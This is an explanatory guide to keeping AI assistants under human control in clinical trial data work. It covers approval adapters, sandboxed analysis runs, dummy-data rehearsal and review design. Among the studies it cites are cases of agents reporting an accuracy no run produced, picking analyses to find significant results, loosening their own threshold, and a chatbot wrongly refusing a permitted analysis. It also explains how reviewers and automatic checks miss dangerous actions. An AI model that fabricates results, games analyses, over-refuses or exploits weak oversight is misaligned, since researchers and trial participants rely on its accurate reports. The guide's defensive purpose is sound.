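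Reusing the first approval would not be reasonable for participant 0388, who also has a potassium of 45 on record. That participant has a different laboratory report, so the adapter does not reuse the approval. If the software compared only the test name and the old value, the two cases would match, and participant 0388 would also get a 4.5, even if the 45 was really an albumin result. In the paper's replay of past decisions, reuse saved few reviews in one kind of work and led to frequent disagreement in another.

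The adapter still needs the version check in addition to these four. If a coordinator types 6.3 directly into the form, the ledger has no entry for that change, so the approved 4.5 would still pass all four. The approved content has to include the old version number, and the adapter has to compare that number with the record when it writes. The team should also add a check for approvals that the coordinator has withdrawn.

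### After the adapter tries to write

Sometimes the adapter cannot determine whether a change was saved. For example, the connection may fail after the database saves 4.5 but before confirmation arrives. If the adapter simply retries, the version check will find version 2 and report a conflict with another edit, even though the adapter's first attempt made that edit. Without a version check, a retry could apply the change twice.

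The solution is to give every request a unique number that stays the same on each attempt. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes a refusal, where the system knows that nothing changed, from an uncertain result. After an uncertain result, the software must first look up the original request and must not submit an equivalent new one. A successful write returns a receipt that links the request to the values before and after the change. The team can store this receipt with suggestion 1047.

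### What the design assumes and what remains untested

The four checks give no protection if an agent can access the adapter's credential or any other credential that allows writing. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest several ways to prevent this, including a short-lived token that works for only one approved change. They also note that common coding agents often run commands where they can access the user's own credentials, so a team can't assume that its existing software keeps agents and credentials separate.

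The design also assumes that the adapter, the manager, the ledger and the program that checks the routes all work as intended. Someone who controls one of them can defeat the protection. Control of the agent is enough to stop a correction but not to forge an approval. Each approval step has a single decision-maker, so a team that wants the coordinator and the investigator to jointly approve a step would have to extend the design.

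The evidence so far is limited. The authors tested the route check on 999 artificial workflows, some with deliberate faults such as a missing approval step, and it classified all of them correctly. They also reconstructed stored content from public records of code review, translation and writing assistance, and all 252,386 reconstructions matched their hashes. These results show that the route check and the record-keeping can work. The authors did not test whether an agent could get around the adapter, and they did not compare the design with an approval system in daily use. The public records contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the authors invented that information to test the authority check. None of the data came from medical research.

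Nor can the design tell whether the coordinator read the laboratory report correctly, so an approved error passes every check.

The authors surveyed existing agent products and workflow systems and found none that made all four checks as supplied, so a team would have to build part of the arrangement. The checks take hardly any time, since a related gate that Santos-Grueiro tested added less than a millisecond on average. The work is in building, validating and maintaining the adapter. For a small study with a few corrections a week, it is probably better to keep potassium at level 2 and have the coordinator type them in.

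### One field, a batch or a whole copy

The potassium correction affects one field. A model that reviews a whole database may produce hundreds of suggestions, so the team has to decide how many changes one approval can cover.

| Method | What the person approves | If the data have changed since |
|---|---|---|
| Field by field | One new value, with its own source | The adapter refuses that change |
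| Batch | A fixed list of changes | The adapter refuses the stale items, or the whole list if they depend on each other |
| Merged copy | Every difference between the original and an edited copy | Someone must resolve each conflict |

Approving each field separately is slow, but it is safest for values that must be checked against the source. Batch approval makes sense when one piece of evidence supports every change. For changes that site staff can't make themselves, Royal Papworth Hospital's *OpenClinica Data Changes* allows one line of a request to cover several participants only if they need exactly the same change. It also requires someone other than the person making the change to authorise the request.

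A single correction applied to many values can be wrong for some of them. Suppose one hospital has 30 potassium results above 20, and the model suggests dividing them all by ten. In 29 cases, someone left out the decimal point, but the thirtieth is an albumin result entered in the wrong field. A reviewer who checks five of the 30 at random against their laboratory reports has only a one-in-six chance of checking the albumin result. *Data Entry Processes* recommends correcting mistakes in electronic laboratory files at the source where possible. The laboratory can then send a new file, so nobody has to guess which values to divide.

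When a batch is appropriate, the reviewer should approve the complete list of old and new values, not the rule "divide by ten", because the rule might also apply to results that arrive after the approval. Each item needs its own hash and version number so the adapter can reject one stale item without invalidating the rest. Because the audit trail records changes field by field, a batch of 30 corrections should produce 30 entries.

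With a merged copy, the model edits a separate copy of the whole dataset, and people review the differences before merging any changes into the record. Programmers work this way with code. A program, not the model, should list the differences. The team can also run its automatic checks on the edited copy and see the combined effect of all the changes.

If the blood pressure trial collects its 192,000 values over a year, sites will enter about 3,700 new values during a one-week review of the edited copy. Replacing the record with that copy would erase them, so the team has to compare the original snapshot, the edited copy and the current record. For participant 0212, these might show 45, 4.5 and 6.3. The model and the second coordinator have both changed the value, so a person has to check it with the laboratory. If only the sites have changed a value, the current one stays. If only the model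 has changed it, the change becomes an ordinary suggestion with its own source, version and approval.

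## Keeping analysis code and results under human control

The assistant in the blood pressure trial can't change a potassium result through its own database account, but it can write a script that changes it. A script has the permissions of whoever runs it, and the statistician can usually write to folders that the assistant can't open.

Suppose one hospital reports potassium in milligrams per decilitre, and the statistician asks the model for a script that converts the results to millimoles per litre. The script reads the laboratory extract, divides that hospital's results by 3.91 and saves the table under the same file name, overwriting the original. A result of 18.8 correctly becomes 4.8, but if the script doesn't also update the units column, a second run turns the 4.8 into 1.2. The range check won't open a query, because it runs only on data entry.

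### From a proposed script to a result

The team can prevent this by separating the writing of code from the running of it:

1. The model puts its code on a branch, a parallel version of the code that leaves the approved version alone. Its credential lets it add to the branch but not merge anything into the approved version.
2. A person reads the differences between the two versions line by line, then merges or rejects them.
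3. A service that the model doesn't control runs the merged version in a fixed software environment. The script can read the input data but not change them, and it writes its results to a new folder.
4. The service calculates a hash of every input file before and after the run. Matching hashes show that the inputs are the same.

Many code platforms automatically run tests on each new branch. Those tests execute the model's code before anyone has reviewed it, so the test machine should hold no study data and no passwords.

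On a Linux machine, the third and fourth steps might look like this. Docker is a program that runs software in a container, an isolated environment with its own fixed set of packages.

```bash
set -e
sha256sum --check --quiet /trial/approved/inputs.sha256
mkdir /trial/runs/run-014     # stops if the folder already exists
docker run --rm --network none \
  --mount type=bind,src=/trial/snapshot,dst=/inputs,readonly \
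  --mount type=bind,src=/trial/approved/code,dst=/code,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src=/trial/runs/run-014,dst=/outputs \
  "$IMAGE" Rscript /code/potassium.R || echo "The analysis failed"
sha256sum --check --quiet /trial/approved/inputs.sha256
```

`$IMAGE` stands for the exact version of the software environment, so an updated statistics package can't change a result unnoticed. With these settings, the unit conversion script would stop with an error when it tried to overwrite its input. It also couldn't reach the live database or send data anywhere, because the container has no network connection.

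The last check is useful even when the inputs are read-only, because it catches cases where a colleague replaces the extract during a long run or someone leaves `readonly` out of the command. It doesn't detect extra files, so the script should open its inputs by name. The model should not be able to start containers, because whoever starts a container chooses which folders it can change.

Some systems run model-written code automatically. In *SurroPilot* (2026), a platform for analysing clinical trials, a model writes R code to clean the dataset and the software runs it. If the code fails, the model switches to the role of inspector within the same conversation and tries to fix it. This helps when code crashes, but it would not have flagged the unit conversion script, which would have run without an error. Automatic runs are reasonable for scratch work as long as the inputs are read-only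 and nobody reports the results before a review.

Fritsche Lab's *Recommended LLM Tools and Platforms* (2026), a research group's guide for its members, is much stricter. It tells them to give coding agents a workspace that contains only code, and never to connect folders of protected data to an agent's session. The agent works from descriptions of the data and made-up examples. People review its changes, and code moves only in the approved direction, so that sensitive outputs don't end up where the agent can read them. But the agent can't see why its code fails on the real data, so someone has to check that the error message doesn't quote a participant's values and then pass it on.

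### A record that only executed code can add to

A model can make up a result even when its inputs are well controlled. *Confining Nondeterminism* (Kim and Ailamaki, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who asks an agent whether a change to the training images improves an image classifier. The agent reports an accuracy of 94%, although no run produced that number, and a later comparison uses it. The agent had the tools to measure the accuracy, but nothing ensured that the number it reported came from a measurement.

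A proposal published in July 2026 divides a research project into two layers. The lower layer is an engine that stores the data, the code, the results and a plan. The plan is a network of steps, each with its input files and single output file listed. The upper layer is the researcher and the model, which can both read the stored results but can change the project only by editing the plan. Adding code counts as an edit, and the engine runs the new code.

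Five rules govern the two layers:

1. Every step in the engine is deterministic, so running it again on the same versions of its inputs gives exactly the same file.
2. The engine only adds to the record and never overwrites anything. A corrected script becomes a new version next to the old one.
3. The model's proposed edit to the plan is the only place where chance enters.
4. A repeated request on an unchanged project gets the same answer. The engine reuses the earlier edit instead of asking the model again.
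5. Only an executed step can add a result to the record. Kim and Ailamaki call this the evidence gate.

Under the fifth rule, the claim of 94% can become either a note or an edit that adds an evaluation step to the plan. If that step runs and calculates 91%, the record contains 91%.

The same structure would help with the potassium conversion. If someone corrects the factor of 3.91, the engine uses its record of dependencies to mark the affected tables as out of date, but not the dizziness table, which doesn't use the factor. Without such a record, the statistician has to remember every result the old factor affected, or rerun everything.

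None of the five rules requires a named person to approve an edit, so a trial would have to add the branch review. The first rule is also harder to follow than it sounds, because random numbers, time stamps and parallel calculations can make two runs differ slightly.

This paper proposes a design but doesn't evaluate it. Kim and Ailamaki promise a prototype and early results in a full version, which doesn't appear to have come out yet. But many parts of the design already exist. Workflow tools such as Make and Nextflow rerun only the steps that a change affects, and version control keeps the old code. A team could get much of the benefit by combining these tools with one permission that lets only the workflow's account write to the results folder.

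### Computed correctly, but wrong

Kim and Ailamaki compare the model to the part of a database that decides how to carry out a query. A bad choice there slows the query but doesn't change the answer. In their design, the model "may still be wrong, but only about what to try next". That is less reassuring for research than for databases, because two analysis plans can give different answers to what looks like the same question.

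Suppose the trial's plan asks whether the drug raises the risk of a potassium above 5.5. The model writes a script that first keeps only participants with all six visits, which looks like ordinary cleaning. But the doctors stop the drug when potassium gets too high, and some of those participants make no further visits. With 200 people in each group, the results might be:

| Participants counted | Drug: potassium ever above 5.5 | Placebo: potassium ever above 5.5 |
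|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30 of 200 (15%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Only those with all six visits | 6 of 176 (3.4%) | 8 of 198 (4.0%) |

The script analyzes only the people who finished the trial, although the plan was to analyze everyone who entered it. As a result, the drug looks slightly safer than the placebo when it actually triples the risk. The inputs are unchanged, anyone can reproduce the numbers, and they would pass the evidence gate. A reviewer who checks only whether the code works would miss the error.

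In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeat a published analysis of 7,802 eyes with macular degeneration. When the model wrote its own plan, all six runs in two of its three modes dropped the same 184 eyes from one analysis, because the code used a strict inequality where the original included the boundary value. The code ran without error, and the median times to each outcome were almost identical to the published ones.

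A detailed plan from the researchers fixed the missing eyes in nearly every run but didn't prevent a different error. The plan included an instruction to leave the number of injections out of a formula, with the reason, but every run that followed the plan's data structure included it anyway. In four of the eight completed runs, a key estimate came out between 1.22 and 1.26 instead of 1.43. Newer models may follow such instructions better. Researchers should still compare each formula and each rule for including participants with the plan, since plausible results don't show that the code followed it.

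An AI can also copy a number correctly but attach it to the wrong result. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced numbers in papers by AI research agents back to the agents' own files. Of 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other six had no source there. One paper reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only match in the files was a timing of 1.57 seconds. A check that looked for each number anywhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones.

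For the trial's report, the code that calculates a figure should therefore place it in the table, with a link to the step and group it came from. A person still has to check that the label is right. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that compares the words around a number with the labels in the result files. It was right about 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, but it could certify only about a quarter of the numbers. Most of the others were also correct, so a number the program can't certify needs checking but isn't necessarily wrong.

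### Writing the analysis before anyone sees the results

A model that can see the outcomes may choose the analysis that gives the most favourable result. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) tested this with simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect. The researchers asked AI agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose among nine outcomes, each measured at two times, and decide which participants to include.

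A test chosen in advance would give a significant result about 5% of the time by chance. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of the datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. When the researchers ran Luna's programs on new datasets with no effect, only 4% to 6% of the results were significant. Each program was a valid test, so someone reviewing the final code would have found nothing wrong with it. The error came from choosing the test after looking at the data.

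The prompt invited this behaviour, and a trial's plan normally names the main outcome in advance. More reassuringly, in the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested the effect of stating a belief about the answer in the prompt. The agents' estimates hardly moved, but one of the two agents changed its verdict. In one run, it loosened its own threshold to count a p-value of 0.10 as support. A plan should therefore fix how the team will interpret the result, as well as how the team will calculate it.

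Gunsilius and colleagues also propose a correction. They rerun the agent hundreds of times on random parts of the data and measure how much more often it picks the same analysis when the result looks good. This reduced the rate of false findings to about 5% but made real effects harder to detect. The corrected test found one real effect 49% of the time, compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance. They note that fixing the whole analysis beforehand avoids the problem, though it gives up the agent's freedom to explore.

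In a trial, the team can settle the analysis before it learns who received the drug (unblinding) by having the model write the code on dummy data. The dummy dataset has the same columns, units and codes as the real one, but made-up values. The model can rewrite the code any number of times because there is no real effect to find. The team then reviews the code, records the hash of the approved version, unblinds the data and runs that version. If the code crashes on an unexpected date format, the team can fix it and log the reason. The paper should report any change to which participants are included or what the code compares as a decision made after unblinding.

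Dummy data are more useful if the team plants a known answer in them. *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that does this. One agent writes the analysis code without access to the planted answer, another compares the code with the study protocol, and the system then runs the code and checks the result. In the blood pressure trial, the dummy data could include participants who leave after a high potassium reading. The script that kept only people with all six visits would report 3.4% instead of the correct 15%, and the team would catch the error months before the real analysis.

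If no script passes within the permitted number of attempts, that system goes ahead with the last one. In a trial, a script that fails the test should go back to a person instead.

Made-up values rarely reproduce all the oddities of real data, such as a hospital that types "haemolysed" in the result column. A second rehearsal can use real data with the treatment labels shuffled at random, which hides the drug's effect but keeps the oddities. The model should not see the real labels. Unlike a rehearsal with dummy data, this one exposes participants' data.

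### Sending the code to the data

Researchers and their model can also work without direct access to the real data. OpenSAFELY, a British platform for health records, gives researchers dummy data for writing their scripts and runs the scripts on real records after a review. In *ReLEAF*, Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026) tested a similar arrangement with Japanese school data, such as pupils' study times and test scores.

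ReLEAF's researchers first download synthetic data, which a model generates from summary statistics of the real data. Random noise in the statistics limits what anyone can learn about a single pupil. When researchers find something interesting, they send a question and a Python function to the data custodian, the person responsible for the data. The custodian runs the function on the real data and releases the output if it meets the rules.

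The second stage is necessary because synthetic data can mislead. In earlier work by the same group, only 36% of researchers' analyses of synthetic data held up on the real data.

Ito and colleagues tried three versions, each with a different role for the model:

| Participants | The model's role | Requests | Rejected by the human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 graduate students | Three models judged each request before submission | 38, of which 8 withdrawn | 4 |
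| 6 researchers | An optional chatbot reviewed or rewrote the code | 40 | 11 |
| 90 undergraduates | The chatbot could also answer "unsure" | 203 | 13 |

The graduate students tended to follow the majority of the three models instead of learning the rules, so Ito and colleagues replaced the votes with a chatbot that could explain its judgement. The chatbot also made mistakes. It repeatedly refused one researcher's analysis as a privacy risk, and the human reviewer then approved it. It also approved a table it had helped an undergraduate write, which hid the scores of the least active pupils but still showed that there was only one such pupil. The human reviewer rejected the table.

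Most reviews took less than 30 minutes for the researchers' requests and less than 10 for the undergraduates'. The undergraduates' reviews were faster partly because the reviewer didn't read the code closely when the labels made the output clear. Ito and colleagues note that someone could use false labels to smuggle out private information. Code written by a model can also contain wrong labels by accident. For example, a column called "participants with high potassium" would look fine even if the code counted only those who finished the trial.

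These were small studies with one reviewer, who was also an author, and most participants were students. They show that the arrangement can work, but not how well it would work in a busy research group. The undergraduates also looked at the real results for only 124 of their 190 approved requests, so a custodian may spend time on results that nobody reads.

The method's main attraction for a trial is that the model never needs access to participants' records. But it doesn't stop researchers from choosing among results. A researcher who sends 20 slightly different functions and reports the best one has searched the real data, even without seeing a row of it. The custodian should keep every request, and the researcher should report the number of requests in the paper.

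### A second, independent program

Drug companies already use a check, called double programming, that would catch many of these errors. Two programmers write the same analysis from the same plan, and the second doesn't look at the first one's code. A program then compares their results value by value. In the potassium example, one table would show 30 participants with high potassium and the other 6, and the programmers would have to find out why. The statistical programs used as a reference in *ClinAgent* (Yan, 2026) had gone through this process under a sponsor's standard policy.

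A model can write one of the two programs, but running the same model twice is not double programming. In the study by Wu and colleagues, separate sessions lost the same 184 eyes, so their results would have matched. In *ICare-DT* (2026), a paper on forecasting the condition of intensive care patients, a second agent recalculated the results of one test. The paper calls this check "independent in context only" because the agent came from the same model family. A model from another company might make different mistakes, though it may have learned from much of the same code. It is safest for a person to write one program from the plan without seeing the model's version.

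By Yan's figures, programming a large trial takes one to two years of full-time work, and quality control adds 30% to 50%. A smaller team could therefore reserve double programming for the main outcome, the safety results and any dataset with complicated rules. In Yan's test, a model wrote the correct rule for over 96% of the variables in simple datasets but fewer than 55% in complex ones.

Ordinary programs should compare the numbers in tables, but a model can help match the labels. In *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, Lu, Zheng and Han (2026) use a model to recognise when differently worded labels mean the same thing, such as "high potassium" and "hyperkalaemia". Fixed rules then check whether the counts agree. When the labels varied, adding the model raised the share of problems the system found from 59% to 99%.

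Two programs can still produce the same wrong answer if the plan is wrong or vague. If the plan's only instruction is "analyse participants with complete data", both programmers may exclude people who left the study because of high potassium, and comparing their results will show no differences. Someone who understands the drug's risks should read the plan before either programmer starts.

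## Designing human review that catches wrong suggestions

Reading an analysis plan, merging code and approving a correction all depend on a person noticing errors. If that person approves an error, it passes all the technical checks. The most serious objection to read-only assistance is therefore that people accept nearly everything, in which case removing the model's write access only adds a click before its suggestions enter the record.

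Permissions limit the damage from even a careless click, so the objection goes too far in one respect. A coordinator who accepts every suggestion can fill the record with wrong potassium values but can't delete the backups, because suggestions can't affect them. The old values also survive, so the team can reverse a mistake once someone finds it. But the accuracy of the accepted values still depends on how many wrong suggestions the reviewers catch.

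### How often people approve

The largest published numbers come from coding agents, which ask the user's permission before they run commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

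Anthropic published these results to support replacing human approval with an automatic check. The testers also worked in a test environment, where deleting a file would have had no consequences for them, so a coordinator responsible for real participants would probably take more care. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, although people who click quickly also get through more requests, which might explain part of it.

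An approval request should also show what the change will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and attributes 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request displayed a command but not its effect on the files. A coordinator would have the same problem with a button that reads "apply update to result 20817". The button should read "participant 0212, visit 3, potassium: change 45 to 4.5 mmol/L".

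People seem to reject more when they have something meaningful to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests, so they don't simply approve everything. Some of the plan rejections must be matters of taste, so users wouldn't necessarily catch 39% of errors.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people over months as they repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in public software projects. Between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes halved, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study did not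 measure its quality.

### Why an obvious error is a weak test

A survey experiment on data cleaning gives a more hopeful result. AbdElazim, Islam and Milani (2026), in *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning*, gave 51 participants, mostly from technical jobs, small tables of invented people based on Canadian census data:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Flag records that look incorrect or suspicious | 31 of 51 flagged at least one unusual but valid record |
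| Reconsider after an expert flags some records | 31 of the 46 who changed a decision moved towards the expert |
| Check records with odd but valid formatting, such as "BACHELORS" in capitals | 29 of 51 flagged at least one |
| Fill in a missing income where zero would be reasonable | 34 of 51 left it blank |
| Reconsider a teacher's education after a model recommends "High School" | 5 of 51 switched to the model's answer |

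The last row is weak evidence that people resist bad advice from a machine, because the advice was plainly wrong. Most people know that teachers usually have a degree, so the participants could reject "High School" without checking anything. Automation bias does the most damage when the wrong answer is plausible, as 4.8 is for potassium. Suggesting "College diploma" for the teacher would have been a better test.

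The participants had also recorded their own answers before seeing the model's, and they faced one such question instead of a long queue. With only 51 people, the true rate of switching could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%, and at the upper end about one reviewer in five would accept even an obvious mistake.

The other results are more worrying for a trial. Flagging an unusual record isn't necessarily a mistake, since the task also asked for suspicious records, and in a trial a flag would only lead to a query. Suggesting a normal value to replace an unusual one is more dangerous. A model treats a potassium of 8.4 as an error because most people's results are lower, and the reviewer doubts it for the same reason. Their agreement is therefore very weak evidence of an error, since the participant's kidneys may be failing.

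Leaving gaps can also cause harm. A coordinator who is unsure about a potassium value of 8.4 may blank the field, even though the laboratory report would show whether it is correct. If participants with high potassium lose more results this way, the drug will look safer than it is.

### Subtly wrong advice

Randomised trials with doctors come closer to testing whether reviewers catch wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six fictitious patients in 2025 and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

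Some of that gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice, because the comparison group received correct recommendations for all six patients. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects. But the trial may also understate how much a wrong recommendation influences someone who reads it, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted the model.

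Reviewing a draft that needs only a click to send is even closer to clicking "accept". PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the wrong drafts without edits, according to a summary by epocrates, yet three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

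Review can also work well. *For the record*, an overview of voice tools for clinical notes, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. Doctors who have just seen the patient can compare the note with what they remember, which may explain some of the drop. According to the same overview, omissions are especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

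### Does it help to show the source?

A coordinator can't remember a participant's potassium level, so they have to check the laboratory report where a doctor could rely on memory. Two studies from 2026 tested the effect of showing reviewers a source next to an AI's answer.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied how people review debt cases in which the defendant never responds. The reviewer searches about 55 pages of filings for facts such as the date of the last payment and decides whether each case meets seven legal requirements. The researchers trained 66 law students and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant that recommended an answer for each requirement, with quotes from the filings. Across 204 paired case reviews, the assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time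 per requirement.

The assistant's method for producing quotes is worth copying. A model first picked out passages, and a program then searched for each one in the original filing. The assistant discarded any passage the program couldn't find and replaced the rest with text copied directly from the filing. The model wrote its recommendation only after this step, so it couldn't use invented quotes as evidence, though it could still draw the wrong conclusion from real ones.

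Accuracy rose most when the students had to find a specific fact, such as the last payment date, where it went from 78% to 88%. It rose only from 90% to 91% for a requirement that mainly involved comparing two forms. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but sometimes accepted a wrong answer on questions that unassisted students got right. They had up to ten minutes per case, whereas the court's attorneys average four. They also used the assistant for only one session, so they had little time to form habits.

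These results are encouraging because checking a potassium result is also a search for one fact. However, the other study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), found a serious weakness. In it, 46 doctors answered questions about skin disease. Each first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

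The sources made a large difference to whether doctors with the right answer resisted wrong advice:

| When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right | Doctor kept the right answer |
|---|---|
| Doctor judged that no source supported the AI | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| Doctor judged that at least one source supported the AI | 8 of 23 (35%) |

These are small numbers, and the researchers didn't control which sources seemed convincing. Doctors already inclined to believe the AI may have read its sources more generously. Still, the same thing could plausibly happen in a trial. The model might suggest 4.5 and display a laboratory report that shows 4.5 but belongs to another participant or another visit, and the coordinator might accept the suggestion because the numbers match.

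### Who caught which errors at an X-ray laboratory

People may also be better at catching some errors than others. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, had one scientist work with a team of AI agents at a US X-ray facility. The agents ran the instrument, analysed the measurements and chose where to measure next, while a lead agent coordinated them. Afterwards, the researchers used a model to go through the complete transcripts and identify who first caught each error:

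| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 17 (20%) | 14 (9%) | 26 (18%) |
| Lead agent | 41 (47%) | 66 (41%) | 69 (48%) |
| Specialist agents | 29 (33%) | 82 (51%) | 48 (34%) |
| All corrected errors | 87 | 162 | 143 |

The scientist caught relatively few errors, but catching them often required scientific judgement or a look at the actual output. In one case, the agents were supposed to be able to place measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was correct. The scientist looked at a plot and noticed that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and an agent then found the fault in the code. The agents caught nearly all of the scientist's slips, such as a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten.

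The audit counts only errors that somebody caught, so it doesn't show how many everyone missed. It also covers only one scientist using one instrument. Still, it suggests a sensible division of work for the blood pressure trial. Programs can compare units, dates and participant codes, and people can check whether each participant's potassium over time makes medical sense.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a similar change of role among experienced Claude Code users, who turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. Watching the agent and stepping in may be enough when it is working on a scratch copy of the code. Changes to potassium values need checking before they take effect, because doctors act on those values.

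### How many wrong entries remain

A simple formula connects the model's accuracy with the quality of the review:

wrong entries = suggestions × share that are wrong × share of wrong ones that reviewers miss

Suppose the model makes 1,000 suggestions, 50 of them are wrong, and the reviewers catch 70% of the wrong ones. They stop 35, and the other 15 enter the record. If the reviewers caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, about 43 would enter the record.

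The 950 correct suggestions may still make this worthwhile for side-effect codes, which the team can correct later. But one of 15 wrong potassium entries could keep a participant on a dangerous drug. The formula also leaves out correct suggestions that reviewers reject and data errors that the model misses.

A better model reduces the number of wrong entries, but perhaps by less than expected. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) points out that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the remaining errors. If the share of wrong suggestions fell from 5% to 1%, a batch of 1,000 would contain 10. Reviewers would miss three of these if they still caught 70%, but eight if they became less careful and caught only 20%.

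A second reviewer who also catches 70%, independently of the first, would reduce the 15 wrong entries to between four and five. In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same things. Suppose 30 of the 50 wrong suggestions are easy to spot, and each reviewer catches 95% of them. The other 20 are hard, perhaps because the report belongs to the right participant but the wrong visit, and each reviewer catches only 32.5%. Each person still catches 70% overall:

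| | Easy errors left | Hard errors left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| After one reviewer | 1.5 | 13.5 | 15 |
| After two reviewers | 0.1 | 9.1 | 9.2 |

The second reviewer catches about six errors instead of the ten or eleven expected if the two reviewers missed errors independently, because nearly all the errors the first reviewer misses are hard to spot.

People and automatic checks can also miss the same errors. In Anthropic's test, the automatic check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught six of those 116, but would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the machine's.

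A second model therefore does not automatically replace a second person. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in data that people had extracted from published papers, then asked a model to check them. The model missed 40 cells where the researchers had swapped rows or columns, and it cited page numbers to support the wrong entries. Current models may do better, but a simple comparison of participant codes can find a swapped row.

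### Building the review step

The review screen should show the laboratory report beside the suggestion. A program should fetch the report using the participant code and visit, so that the model doesn't choose the document. The participant code, sample date and unit should be as easy to see as the result, and the program should block acceptance if any of them doesn't match the record. This would catch a convincing report from the wrong visit, which a busy coordinator might miss.

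The second choice is whether the reviewer sees the model's answer before making a decision. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 people labelled texts, some with suggestions from a model. The suggestions shifted the labels towards the model's pattern and made people more confident, but not faster. The model also appeared much more accurate when measured against those labels than against labels from people who had worked alone. For the same reason, a high acceptance rate isn't good evidence that a trial team's model is accurate.

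For potassium, the coordinator can open the report and type the result before the software reveals the suggestion. If the two values agree, the coordinator saves the result. If they differ, the software prompts the coordinator to recheck the report. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled texts in several languages, hid the model's output in the same way and then had an expert review the disagreements. The comparison helped find people's mistakes as well as the model's, because the model had sometimes found examples that people overlooked.

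Reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's suggestion can still be swayed into a wrong answer. The doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues had also answered first, but they still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a source seemed to support the AI. The order doesn't always matter much, either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial in which doctors did better with an AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. It seems wise to require a written reason when a coordinator switches to the model's value, and to send the case to a second person if the field affects the main outcome. Showing the suggestion immediately is probably fine for side-effect codes, where the site's own words are already on the screen.

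A warning next to doubtful suggestions may help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. A green light could also make people less careful with an error that all three models miss.

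### Planting errors on purpose

A team can estimate what share of wrong suggestions its own reviewers catch, which these studies can't show, by planting some suggestions that it knows are wrong. If the reviewers reject 14 of 20 planted errors, they catch about 70%, although the true figure could be anywhere from 48% to 85%. If they reject 70 of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 78%. A small study can therefore use this method to detect a large drop in the catch rate, but not a modest one.

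The planted errors have to resemble the model's real mistakes, or the team will repeat the weakness of the teacher question. The best source is earlier suggestions that were later found to be wrong. The team can also suggest 4.6 when the true result is 6.4, use a report from the wrong visit, or mix up two units. To test for omissions, it can remove a known doubtful value from the model's list and see whether the data manager still finds it.

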